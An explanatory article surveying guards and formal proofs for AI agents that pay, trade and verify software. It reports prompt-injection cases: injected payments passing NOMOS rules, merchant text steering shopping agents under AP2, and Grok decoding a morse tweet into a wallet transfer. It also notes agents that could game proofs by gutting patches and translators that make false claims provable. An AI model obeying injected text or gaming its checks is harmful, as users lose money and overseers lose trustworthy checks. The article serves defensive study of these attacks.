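Ciliberto and colleagues formalized the system and checked their proofs in Lean, but they report no trials with working agents. They leave open how often agents could find the proofs they need, how long that would take, and what it would cost. They suggest measuring completed tasks alongside violations and refusals, so that a system can't score well by refusing everything.

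### What an appointed expert can't settle

The hotel ratings come from the AI model that the family and the agency agreed on, and the contract treats them as true. If the model was wrong to give the Hotel Aurora an 8, the proof for the booking is still valid.

A hotel could also write its description to appeal to the rating model. Keeping the first rating stops the agent from asking repeatedly until it gets a 7, but it also preserves errors, so the family would miss out on a good hotel if the Hotel Belvedere's 5 was a mistake.

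The parties can reduce these risks by testing the model on misleading descriptions before they sign, and by agreeing on what evidence it will receive and when new evidence justifies another rating. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that someone would still have to evaluate whether these measures work.

### Deciding by policy instead

A system can also use fixed rules to decide whether to allow an action, so that the agent doesn't have to prove anything. For example, a rule could limit each of the three nights to 600 euros. This keeps the total within 1,800 euros, but it would refuse a 900-euro night followed by two 500-euro nights, even though the total of 1,900 euros is within the budget. Somebody also has to make sure that the rules prevent every harm they are meant to prevent, whereas Proof-Carrying Contracts requires a separate argument for each action.

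Policies are easier to test, however, because they work with existing agents.

### NOMOS: turning written policies into rules

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules, which an ordinary program then applies to every tool call. For example, the model turns "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights when the ticket is basic economy. The program takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an injected claim that the user has approved a payment doesn't count as approval.

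The model reads the policy five times, and a rule is kept only if it wins a majority vote across the readings. Ordinary code also checks whether each rule can work. One retail policy required the agent to authenticate customers before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. The checks exempted those two tools. Across an airline policy and a retail policy, the checks repaired or rejected 36 of 132 proposed rules. In a separate test without the checks and the vote, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

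These checks do not prove that the rules match the policy. The basic economy rule also blocked cabin changes that the airline's policy allows. Another instruction was to check that a bill is overdue before asking a customer to pay it. The model reversed its meaning and wrote a rule that blocked payment requests for overdue bills. The rule passed every check, and Yu and colleagues caught it only by replaying old conversations, in which it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs.

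To test the rules against prompt injection, the researchers used AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs ordinary tasks with hidden malicious instructions. They wrote a one-page banking policy, which became three rules:

- The agent may pay only people whom the user has named or who appear in the account's history.
- A new password must come from the user.
- The agent may not make a change that the user didn't ask for.

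In 183 of the 432 banking tests, the agent attempted a call that contained the attacker's account or password, and the program blocked every such call. Without the rules, the standard attacks succeeded in 46.5% of tests.

But in 15 of the 432 tests, the agent sent an injected payment to someone the user had paid before, such as a recent dinner companion, and the payment went through. With a different model, this happened in 11 of 140 tests, and the payments totaled $41,250. Of that, $40,000 came from one task in which the user had only asked a question. The benchmark doesn't count these payments as successful attacks because the attacker didn't get the money, but the user still lost it.

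The program allowed the payments because it treats any payment to a known recipient as one the user requested. Requiring a proof wouldn't have helped if the clause had been equally loose, because the agent could easily have proved that the recipient was in the account's history. A better clause would link each payment to a specific request, but Yu and colleagues haven't tested such a clause.

The rules also blocked some legitimate work, and how much depended on the kind of task.

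| Tasks | Successful attacks, without and with the rules | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5%, 0.0% | 79.2%, 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0%, 3.6% | 75.0%, 70.0% |
| Email, calendar and files | 7.3%, 0.0% | 87.5%, 65.0% |
| Workplace chat | 70.5%, 0.0% | 90.5%, 14.3% |

In workplace chat, users often ask an agent to open a link or contact someone mentioned in a message. The rules allow only links and people that the user has named, so they block these requests as they would block attacks. In one banking task, the program also blocks a bill payment the user asked for, because the account number appears only in the bill.

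Yu and colleagues wrote the AgentDojo policies and the more adaptive attacks themselves, and their company hasn't released the software. They also tested the system on τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark that comes with its own policies. Measured against a separate set of handwritten rules, the share of the agent's changes that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tasks. Using the system didn't significantly reduce the number of tasks completed in either case.

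### LeanGuard: proving that the guard applies its policy correctly

NOMOS applies its rules with ordinary code, and a bug in that code could let a forbidden call through. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) use Lean to write both the policy and the program that applies it. LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no rule forbids it, and no check has failed because of missing or invalid data. Rules can also refer to earlier events, for example by requiring the agent to look up an order before changing it.

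In one example, an attacker injects a note instructing a shopping agent to charge a price difference to the attacker's gift card. LeanGuard blocks the call because the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange and the card isn't on the customer's account. It also lists the rules the call broke, so the agent can ask the customer to confirm and then submit a corrected call.

A theorem establishes that, for every policy and every history of events, LeanGuard allows a call only when the policy's logical meaning allows it. It was proved once, so the agent doesn't have to supply a proof for each call. The theorem doesn't show that the Lean policy matches the original written policy. An AI tool drafted the 45 rules for τ²-bench, and people reviewed and corrected them.

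Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models on τ²-bench. Without LeanGuard, at least 33 forbidden calls took effect, in 28 of 1,390 runs; with it, none did. Task success was 72.7% without LeanGuard and 70.9% when it explained its refusals, a difference that could be due to chance. When it refused without explanation, success fell to 68.9%.

A language model checked the runs against the original written policy and flagged 9.7% of unguarded runs and 6.5% of guarded runs with explanations. Some of these flags were mistaken, but others concerned requirements missing from the Lean rules.

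On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct prompt injections from 57.9% to 5.9%. The share of ordinary tasks the agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, largely because the researchers had given them permission to read data but not to change it. These results overstate how much protection a policy that allowed useful changes would provide. The telecom tasks are a fairer test because they rarely require changes. On those tasks, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 55.1% to 2.4%, and the agents completed about 75% of ordinary tasks with or without it.

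LeanGuard can't stop harm that comes from what an agent says. These attacks still succeeded in 30.2% of customer service and travel runs with the guard, compared with 41.0% without it.

Lean can also search for a corrected call and prove that the policy allows it. Lean found an allowed alternative for 88 of 252 calls that LeanGuard had refused because of a wrong value, such as the wrong payment method. Finding one typically took 2 milliseconds. In 18 cases, Lean replaced a travel certificate with a payment card. The policy allows this, but a customer who wanted to use up the certificate might object. The researchers ran the search on recorded refusals, so they don't know whether agents would finish more tasks if offered the corrections.

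### Lean checks for financial agents

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie and Rashi, 2026) proposes a similar check for agents that trade or manage money. A compliance officer writes a rule in English, such as a ban on trades above 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, translates the rule into Lean. When an agent proposes a trade, the system turns the claim that the trade obeys the rule into a mathematical statement, and the trade goes ahead only if Lean can verify it. For a simple comparison between a trade's value and a limit, Lean can find the proof automatically.

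Rashie and Rashi argue that this would satisfy US market rules that require brokers to block orders above preset limits. They propose an architecture and a plan for introducing it in stages, but they don't test how well it protects anyone. They promise "cryptographic-level compliance certainty at microsecond latency", but their speed figure, 5 microseconds per check, comes from Amazon's access-control language Cedar.

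According to Ciliberto and colleagues, the proposal also lacks an argument connecting an approved action to everything that might happen while it runs. Suppose the limit is $10 million and an agent orders 50,000 shares at the market price. At $200 a share when Lean checks the order, the total is exactly at the limit, but if the price rises to $202 before the order goes through, the firm spends $10.1 million. Under Proof-Carrying Contracts, the tool's model would have to include such price changes, so the agent would have to order fewer shares or set a maximum price.

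Rashie and Rashi consider the translation from English to Lean the system's main weakness. An attacker might manipulate Aristotle into writing valid Lean code that permits a forbidden trade. A rule can also be mistranslated without an attacker. "Available daily capital" might mean the firm's capital at the start of the day or whatever remains after earlier trades, and Lean would accept either translation.

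## What happens when every rule is obeyed and the user still loses?

Even if a rule is translated correctly and enforced without error, it leaves the agent with choices, and the user can lose money through them. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A specification permits some outcomes and forbids the rest.
2. Some of the permitted outcomes are bad for the user.
3. An agent that someone has misled, or that serves someone else, can choose one of those.
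4. Enforcing the specification therefore limits the user's loss but doesn't make the agent loyal.

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy running shoes in size 10 for at most $120. A shop lists two suitable pairs that the user would like equally, one for $80 and one for $115. A loyal agent, one that chooses among the permitted outcomes according to the user's interests, buys the $80 pair. An agent whose provider earns a commission on the other pair buys that one, and the user loses $35. Both agents comply with the $120 limit, so checking the limit can't distinguish them. The intent gap is the difference between what the user wanted (suitable shoes at a good price) and what the rule requires (a price of at most $120).

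The first premise is true by definition. The second fails if the user names the exact shoe, shop and price, because the agent then has nothing to choose and the user needs only execution fidelity. In that case, though, the user has already done the shopping that the agent was meant to do. The third depends on how easily people can mislead agents, which researchers can measure. The conclusion also assumes that somebody has set a limit.

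### What AP2's signatures prove

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a useful test of the argument because its designers expect agents to go wrong. Google announced it in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, is now taking over its standardization. Merchants and payment companies use it to check that a person authorized an agent's purchase. The first version has three signed documents, called mandates:

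- **The intent mandate** records what the user wants. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) gives the example "buy concert tickets under $100 when they go on sale".
- **The cart mandate** fixes the items and the price. The merchant signs it, and so does the shopper, if present.
- **The payment mandate** authorizes one payment method, such as a particular card, for that cart.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* reorganizes these into a checkout mandate and a payment mandate, each either open or closed. An open mandate contains the user's limits, such as a budget, and a closed one covers a single finished purchase. A user who is present approves the closed mandates on a screen that ordinary code, not a language model, must control. If the user is absent, the agent signs the closed mandates with its own key, and the merchant and payment companies check them against the limits the user signed earlier.

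A valid signature shows that the key holder approved exactly this data. If anyone changes the price afterwards, the signature no longer matches. The payment mandate also contains a code computed from the cart, so nobody can use it to pay for a different cart. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what each party approved.

None of this shows that the cart was a good choice. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an early study of attacks on AP2, points out that the protocol secures the execution of a transaction but not the reasoning that led to it. If someone manipulates that reasoning, the agent can produce a valid mandate for something the user didn't want.

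AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* largely accepts this argument. It assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. If an agent chooses badly, the limits in the mandates are supposed to bound the damage. The version 0.2 specification goes further, saying that the limits let a merchant or payment company verify that a purchase matches the user's intent. But those companies can verify only that a purchase matches the limits, as the purchase of the $115 shoes does.

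### How often merchant text changed the purchase

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested whether text in a merchant's product descriptions could make an agent act against its user while every AP2 check still passed. It used AP2's own sample software with fictional users and assumed that the user and the wallet were honest.

| What the agent did | Success rate | Scenarios |
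|---|---|---|
| Looked up another user's payment methods | 90% | 50 |
| Built a cart that differed from what the merchant had displayed | 56% | 50 |
| Chose a more expensive product over a cheaper one that met the request | 73.3% | 90 |

The first two rates are for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the default model in AP2's samples, and the third is for a successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The first two come from the last of three rounds of testing. In the first round they were 32% and 14%, so the table shows what a persistent merchant might achieve rather than the result of a typical attempt.

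The third kind of harm is the closest to the shoe example, and models varied widely in how often they fell for it. The rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3% across seventeen Google models, and was 41.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 tended to check with the merchant or suggest another product instead of accepting the merchant's claims.

The third premise therefore holds better for some agents than for others, but a user can't easily tell which agents are safe. Google's more capable Pro models did no better than most of its cheap ones, and moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to its successor tripled the rate. A protocol open to any agent also can't depend on everyone choosing a resistant model.

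The problem also occurs outside AP2. On uAgents, an unrelated system for connecting agents, the agent chose the more expensive product in all 30 trials with the merchant's text and in none of the 30 without it. On a third system, CoralOS, the figures were 29 of 30 and 0 of 30. Google's consumer assistant ignored the text in all eight trials when a user pasted it into the chat. When the assistant fetched the same text from a web page, which is how it would normally receive a merchant's description, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials.

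Comparisons like these can be a rough test of loyalty. The request, products and prices stay the same, so a loyal agent's choice should too, unless the text gives the user a good reason to pay more. A researcher could test for conflicts of interest the same way, by changing only the commission the agent's provider earns.

### Two harms closed, one shown to the user

Louck and colleagues also designed extra checks for AP2. They removed the agent's ability to name an account so that it can't look up a stranger's payment methods. The agent can only request a single-use token for the current session, and the wallet identifies whose session it is.

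To protect the cart, software records every product and price when the merchant displays it. It then rejects a cart if a product, price or payee doesn't match the record, if the quantity exceeds the request, or if the total isn't the sum of the line items. In the tests, these checks prevented the first two kinds of harm without blocking any honest purchases.

But the checks accepted all 68 of the tested carts in which an agent had been steered to a more expensive product. Each cart contained a displayed product at its displayed price, so there was no mismatch to find. The researchers therefore added a rule that, if the user hasn't set a budget, the software must ask for confirmation before the agent buys anything that costs more than the cheapest product that meets the request.

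This rule would have prompted a question about all 68 carts, but it doesn't distinguish manipulation from a sensible choice. Of 24 honest requests where the more expensive product was the right one, the software asked about all 16 that had no budget and none of the 8 that had one.

Louck and colleagues say that setting a budget removes the unnecessary questions without reducing the protection. That seems too optimistic, because the rule treats a budget as approval to spend up to that amount. With a budget of $120, an agent could be steered to the $115 shoes and buy them without asking. The rule also misses a poor product that costs no more than the alternatives.

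Google has accepted the payment lookup as a bug of moderate severity. When the paper was written, Google was still reviewing the report about product choice. If it decides no fix is needed, it will in effect be treating such steering as normal behavior.

### The Grok wallet: a valid order from the right account

The theft from the Grok-linked wallet in May 2026 did not involve a stolen key. Bankr, the service behind Bankrbot, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet sent in morse*, Grok decoded a stranger's message and posted the result, which was an order to send the tokens. Bankrbot carried out the order, which came from the account that controlled the wallet and had permission to make transfers.

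A membership token had reportedly widened the wallet's permissions. CryptoSlate says the attacker found the token in the wallet, while BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* says the attacker sent it as a gift. About 80% of the money came back, but only because the parties later reached an arrangement.

This loss was easy to prevent. Bankr's developer said that an earlier version of the agent had ignored Grok's replies to keep one model's output from becoming another's command, but that this block was left out when the agent was rewritten. A list of approved recipients would also have stopped the transfer. The case supports the second premise, but mainly because the set of permitted outcomes was much wider than it needed to be.

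### The Aave trade: $50 million for $36,000 of tokens

On March 12, 2026, someone used Aave's website to exchange $50.4 million of a dollar token for AAVE, the protocol's own token, and received 324 AAVE worth about $36,000. Kulechov (2026), Aave's founder, wrote the same day that the site had warned the user and required them to tick a box, which they did on a phone. According to The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap* (2026), the warning read "High price impact (99.9%)", meaning the order itself would move the price drastically.

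The last step of the trade went through an exchange pool that held only about $73,000, roughly half of it in AAVE. The pool's invariant, x · y = k, held throughout. Under that rule, no payment, however large, can buy a pool's entire reserve, so $50 million could not have bought more than about $36,500 worth of AAVE there.

The trade also met the user's minimum output. DeFi Rate's *A $50M Lesson* (2026) reports an explanation from Aave engineer Martin Grabina that the order allowed the result to fall 1.21% below the quoted terms, and that the user received 0.7% more than quoted. The minimum gave no protection because it was calculated from a ruinous quote.

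The contracts worked as written, but some of the software around them did not. The site sent the order to CoW Swap, a trading service in which third parties called solvers compete to carry out users' trades. Some solvers offered routes that would have returned $5 million to $6 million worth of AAVE. CoW Swap's checking software rejected them because they exceeded an outdated limit on gas. The only quote that passed was for about 329 AAVE, and it set the minimum for the order. (Grabina puts the original quote even lower, at fewer than 140 AAVE.)

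Even at the best of those quotes, the user would have lost about 90% of the money. The user would have been better off spreading the purchase over a long period or not making it at all, but the site only offered the choice of whether to accept this trade. Most of the lost money went to others who profited from the distorted prices. According to an Arkham Intelligence analysis cited by The Block, a company that assembles blocks took about $34 million and a trading bot took about $9.9 million.

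No AI agent was involved, so the third premise isn't even necessary. Users can choose a terrible permitted outcome for themselves.

### Why specifications stay incomplete

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what should happen in every situation. Contracts are usually incomplete because the parties can't foresee everything, and writing a clause for each unlikely event would cost more than it is worth. Some terms, such as a promise to try hard, are also useless because no court could verify whether they were kept.

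Software rules have the same problems. The Aave order had no term covering a nearly empty market. AP2's mandates could require the agent to get good value, but a merchant's computer could not check whether it had.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) apply this theory to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They argue that people manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply many of the missing terms. Someone hired to buy shoes understands that $120 is a limit, not a target, and that they shouldn't pay extra so that a friend can earn a commission. A court may treat such an understanding as part of the agreement, but a program that checks a mandate applies only the terms that someone wrote into it.

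Ciliberto and colleagues cite the same paper when they acknowledge that enforcing a contract can't fix one with the wrong terms. They suggest reviewed templates for common tasks such as payments and bookings, so users don't have to write each agreement from scratch. A template could include protections that users would forget, such as a list of approved recipients, but not what a particular user would have wanted in a situation nobody expected.

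Some of the gaps in the rules are deliberate. People use agents so that they don't have to make every choice themselves, and rules that prevented every bad choice would also remove the discretion an agent needs to make good ones.

### Narrower mandates and budgets

One response is to narrow what the agent is permitted to do. Louck and colleagues took manipulated purchases made by 27 models and applied the two limits that AP2 already supports, a list of allowed payees and a maximum amount.

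| Manipulation | Purchases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payment redirected to someone else | 634 | The list of payees stopped all of them |
| Price raised from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A maximum of $349 stopped all of them |
| Unrequested extra added, with the total unchanged | 597 | The maximum stopped none of them |
| More expensive product chosen | 567 | A tight maximum stopped all of them, but a generous one did not |

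These limits work when someone sets them. But AP2's sample agent for purchases made while the user is present leaves the list of limits empty, and AP2's software finds no violations when the list is empty. A developer who starts from that sample gets valid signatures but no limit on how much the user can lose.

A tight maximum also requires the user to know the right price in advance. If the user sets it at $80 and the shoes go up to $82, the agent can't buy them. A higher maximum avoids this but lets a manipulated agent waste more money. An attacker may then be able to take a little from every transaction, as in the drains that stayed within policy in Ghosh's tests.

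A budget also reveals how much the user is willing to pay, and a merchant who learned it could raise the price to match. AP2 therefore requires agents to show each party only the limits it needs to check.

A budget would not have protected the Aave user, who meant to spend $50 million. Like the trading agents discussed earlier, that user needed a minimum on the amount received, based on an independent price instead of the quote.

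### Competition to fill the order

Competition can give users more than the minimum they set without anyone having to define the best outcome. Blockworks' *CoW Swap seeks to solve the MEV problem in decentralized trading* explains that a user signs a message with a limit price but doesn't specify how to carry out the trade. Solvers then compete to find the best route, so even a self-interested solver has to offer the user a good price to win.

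A solver auction works only if several capable solvers take part and deliver what they offer. In the Aave trade, one solver found a better route and won two auctions in a row, but it never submitted either transaction to the blockchain. It then stopped bidding, which left a worse offer from a weaker solver. CoW Swap acknowledged that its auction had no way to detect this pattern.

A winning solver can also respect the limit and still give the user less than it could. Surplus is what a trade earns beyond its limit. *Recent surplus shifting issues involving CoW AMMs*, a post on CoW's forum, describes a solver that moved surplus from a user to an exchange pool by the way it combined users' orders with the pool's trades. Such a user still receives at least the minimum. CoW's rules forbid solvers from doing this intentionally, so someone has to monitor how they divide the gains.

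Competition over price also doesn't address whether the user should make the trade at all. For shopping agents, competition can be part of the problem, because merchants compete by writing text to influence the agent's choice.

### Asking the user

An agent can ask the user before it does anything unusual. This is the only protection Louck and colleagues could offer against steering toward a more expensive product, and they note that it works only if the user considers the question instead of approving automatically.

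The Aave user had been asked to confirm the trade by ticking a checkbox. The warning was accurate, but it gave the loss as a percentage. DeFi Rate suggests that people would react differently if told they would receive about $35,000 for $50 million. In its account of the incident, CoW Swap called the checkbox "a blunt instrument when the stakes reach $50M". DeFi Rate also reports proposals to make users type a phrase before very large trades.

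Aave responded with Aave Shield, which blocks any trade with a price impact above 25% unless the user turns the protection off in the settings. This makes an accidental confirmation much less likely. However, a $50.4 million trade could still lose up to about $12.6 million, and the block hinders users with a good reason to accept a bad price, such as someone who urgently needs to sell a token few people want.

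Frequent questions also make an agent less useful. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that requiring approval for every action defeats much of the purpose of delegating. At the two highest of the four levels of autonomy in *SoK*, people review an agent's transactions only periodically or just set its goals, so there may be nobody available to answer.

### A duty of loyalty

The law sometimes requires more than following the wording of an agreement. A trustee, for example, generally has to act for the benefit of the person whose property they manage, and can't profit from the position without permission. This duty of loyalty covers choices that no clause mentions, so it addresses the intent gap more directly than any of the technical responses.

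An AI agent can't easily owe such a duty. Ciliberto and colleagues note that the law doesn't generally recognize an agent as a person, and that an obligation wouldn't in itself give the agent a reason to care about breaking it. The duty would have to fall on the company that provides the agent. This would suit the commission on the $115 shoes, because the company could be made to disclose the commission or give it up.

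A claim that the company betrayed the user fits less well when a merchant deceives the agent, since the company was fooled too. The user would probably have to argue that the company was careless, for instance because it chose a model that merchants could steer in 73% of tests when they could steer another in about 1%.

The user would also need evidence. AP2's mandates record what the agent bought, but not what else was available or why the agent rejected it. Louck and colleagues propose a record of displayed products, which would show the alternatives, but a court would still need to know about any payments from merchants to the agent's provider.

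Legal duties mostly help after the loss, and bringing a claim can cost more than a small purchase is worth. Providers would probably respond to the extra liability by raising prices or restricting what their agents can do. Compensation also depends on finding someone who owes it, which is difficult when the money has gone to an anonymous trading bot. In the Aave case, it isn't clear that anyone owed the user a duty. DeFi Rate noted in March 2026 that the CLARITY Act, the main US bill on crypto markets, did not address whether ticking a box counts as informed consent to a trade of that size.

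## Can AI write the specifications as well as the proofs?

AI systems now write proofs about real software that would once have taken experts years, and they can draft specifications too. Proof checkers such as Rocq and Lean catch faulty proofs, but they accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, which can leave users unprotected without anyone noticing.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude, in work with the company Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For comparison, verifying the operating-system kernel seL4 took about twenty person-years.

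Claude did not choose the properties. They came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzzers on open-source libraries. Developers had already written harnesses for it, which are short programs that pass the fuzzer's random input to a library. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these harnesses into theorems:

1. Software compiles the library and the harness into one program, adding checks that make invalid memory accesses crash it.
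2. It combines this program with formal models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the theorem that the program never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, which checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves a new theorem about the patched version.

The theorem covers every input smaller than 64 MB. Some harnesses test for more than crashes, for example that decompressing compressed data returns the original. Because an agent could cheat in the fourth step by patching a library to do almost nothing, Anthropic and Theorem penalized patches and audited all of them.

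A typical proof runs to about 600,000 lines, but people don't need to read them because Rocq checks them. Claude also found hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to reach. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in the libexpat library, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

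The proofs apply to single-threaded programs on RISC-V, a less common type of processor, and don't cover faulty hardware. Other researchers are already extending the method. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete program for x86, a much more widely used type.

### What the harnesses left out

A harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls to a library, so a proof about it covers only that sequence. Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small library that reads data in pieces. Its read function is supposed to stop at the end of the data, but it limits each request to the total length instead of the length that remains. If the data is 64 bytes long and a program asks for 40 bytes twice, the second read starts with only 24 bytes left and continues 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once,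 so the proof succeeds despite the bug.

For 29 of the libraries, Lim and colleagues found that the harness included an average of 22.1% of the functions available to other programs. They used AI agents to write broader harnesses that can make any permitted sequence of calls, which raised the average to 89.3%. Testing with these harnesses exposed new bugs.

Lim and colleagues have released the broader harnesses as challenges for others to prove. Proving them requires an invariant that every call preserves, such as "the reading position never passes the end of the data". Proofs about smart contracts use the same kind of induction. A proof based on one test sequence would cover little of what an attacker could do.

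### Agents on blockchain projects

AI agents have also begun to verify software that protects money. Trail of Bits reviewed part of Miden, a zero-knowledge virtual machine. It runs a program and produces a short cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly, so other people don't have to repeat the computation. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how agents spent six months before the review building a decompiler and a separate program that searches code for flaws, and modeling the virtual machine in Lean.

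These tools found that Miden's code accepted a value from the person running the program without checking it, so that person could have forged signatures and stolen other users' funds. The Lean work also produced 95 machine-checked proofs about Miden's core library. Dahlgren credits the tools as a group with finding the flaw, so the case doesn't show that the proofs caught it. A proof that signature checking works would have missed the flaw if it covered only correct values, rather than every value a thief could supply.

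The blockchain developer Category proved that any transaction its network accepts will be able to pay its gas fees when it runs. Writing that proof by hand took four person-weeks in July 2025. Category says in *finding bugs that frontier models miss* that it would not be surprised if agents could now do more than 95% of the work.

People still do much of the work of deciding what to prove. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), agents helped write 1.6 million lines of proof about a small operating-system kernel. The researchers planned the proof and helped design its specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing the definitions and statements that everyone has to trust was harder than writing the proofs.

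### How a false claim about 3ˣ = 5 became provable

An engineer might describe a property in English and ask an AI model to translate it into Lean. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi et al., 2026) tested whether such translations preserve mistakes in the English. A model that silently fixes a false statement is dangerous because the proof will then appear to confirm what the engineer wrote.

One of their examples starts from the equation 3ˣ = 5. It follows that 3ˣ⁺² = 3² × 3ˣ = 9 × 5 = 45. The researchers changed 45 to 51, which makes the claim false, and gave it to Kimina, an AI system trained to translate mathematics into Lean. Kimina's translation says:

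for every natural number x, if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51.

Natural numbers are the whole numbers from 0 up, and none of them satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ = 3 and 3² = 9. (The real solution is about 1.465.) In logic, an "if" statement is true when its condition can never be met, so Lean accepts a proof of this one. It would also accept a proof that 3ˣ⁺² is a million. When Kimina was given the correct version, with 45, it made x a real number, as it should have.

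The same mistake could make a contract's specification worthless. Suppose a rule for an exchange begins "if the fee is more than 0% and less than 1%", and the AI represents fees as whole percentages. No fee can meet that condition, so a prover would accept any claim about what traders pay, even that they pay nothing.

Cornish and colleagues tested eight systems on thousands of correct steps and altered copies of those steps. All four systems trained specifically for translation often turned false statements into provable ones, and the systems that translated correct statements best did this most often. General-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it significantly less often.

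Feedback from Lean can encourage this behavior. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps unfaithfully, compared with 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In a typical case, a student multiplied two matrices whose sizes didn't match. Lean would not accept the statement, so the system corrected the error despite instructions to preserve it.

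### How often the translation matches

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 198. Two AI judges accepted 131 of these as faithful, or 57.7% of all 227. People then reviewed the other 67 and found that 54 misstated the theorem, while the judges had been too strict about 13.

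Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, accepted 83% of the translations by both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but only 21% of those it had produced itself without tools. It rejected 54 valid translations by the two newer models, and a further review found real errors in only 4 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so it was partly checking its own work, but the same procedure had agreed well with people on earlier cases.

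These results suggest that the best models can usually translate a clear statement into formal language. But a textbook theorem is an easier case, because its author has already worked out what to say. In Balancer's case, the property that mattered was missing from the specification rather than mistranslated.

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests a task closer to ordinary programming, in which models write specifications for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. In a problem about pairs of numbers with no common factor, GPT-5.3-Codex checked only that the two numbers were not both even, so its specification accepted 3 and 6. In another problem, the program had to find the best rectangle according to a formula, but the model's specification accepted any valid rectangle. A specification for a trading agent could fail in the same way if it required a valid trade but not a good price.

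### Specifications copied from memory or from faulty code

An AI system can also write a specification for the wrong program. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe results from SysMoBench, a benchmark in which AI systems write formal models of existing software. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a database that uses a protocol called Raft to keep its copies in agreement, it essentially reproduced the one in the original Raft paper. That model passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Across leading AI systems, the formal models scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for matching the real code.

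Reading the code more closely doesn't help a model write a correct specification if the code is wrong. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines specifications that language models wrote for faulty programs. The models wrote a valid specification that matched the original requirement for only about a quarter of the programs. They failed more often because the faulty code misled them than because their specifications were merely too weak.

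This matters for existing contracts, where the code may be the most detailed description available. If an AI had written a specification from Balancer's code, it might have recorded "round the amount down" as the intended behavior, and a prover would then have confirmed that the contract rounds down.

Learning from a contract's past transactions has a similar weakness. Bobadilla and colleagues wrote 28 invariants by hand, and the automatic generators they tried recovered only 2 of them. An AI needs to learn the user's interests from something besides the program, such as the promises on the protocol's website or a list of general protections.

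### Testing the specification itself

Engineers can test a specification before they rely on it. *VerusEval* (2026) uses three kinds of cases, which also work for the pool that holds 100 A and 100 B:

| Case | Example | What the specification should do |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | A trader asks for 9 B and pays 10 A | Accept it |
| Wrong result | A trader asks for 9 B and pays 9 A | Reject it |
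| Invalid request | A trader asks for all 100 B | Rule out the request |

Suppose an AI writes that the payment must be "the exact price, rounded to a whole unit". The exact price of 9 B is 9.89 A, so this specification accepts both 9 A and 10 A and fails the second test. A rule that the product of the reserves must not decrease passes the test because it rejects a payment of 9 A, which would reduce the product from 10,000 to 109 × 91 = 9,919. *VerusEval* also requires the specification to treat the request in the second test as valid, so that a specification can't pass by ruling out ordinary trades.

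Such tests can also help an AI correct its own work. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), specifications for 4 of 110 programs had a missing input condition or an overly strict result. The researchers added tests that the verifier was supposed to reject, and Claude Opus 4.5 then corrected all four.

An engineer can test a specification by planting a bug in the code and running the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't cover that kind of mistake. If someone had planted a pricing error in Balancer's stable pools in 2022, Certora's two main properties would still have held, exposing the gap three years before the theft. The method depends on planting the right kinds of bugs, but an AI can easily produce thousands of them.

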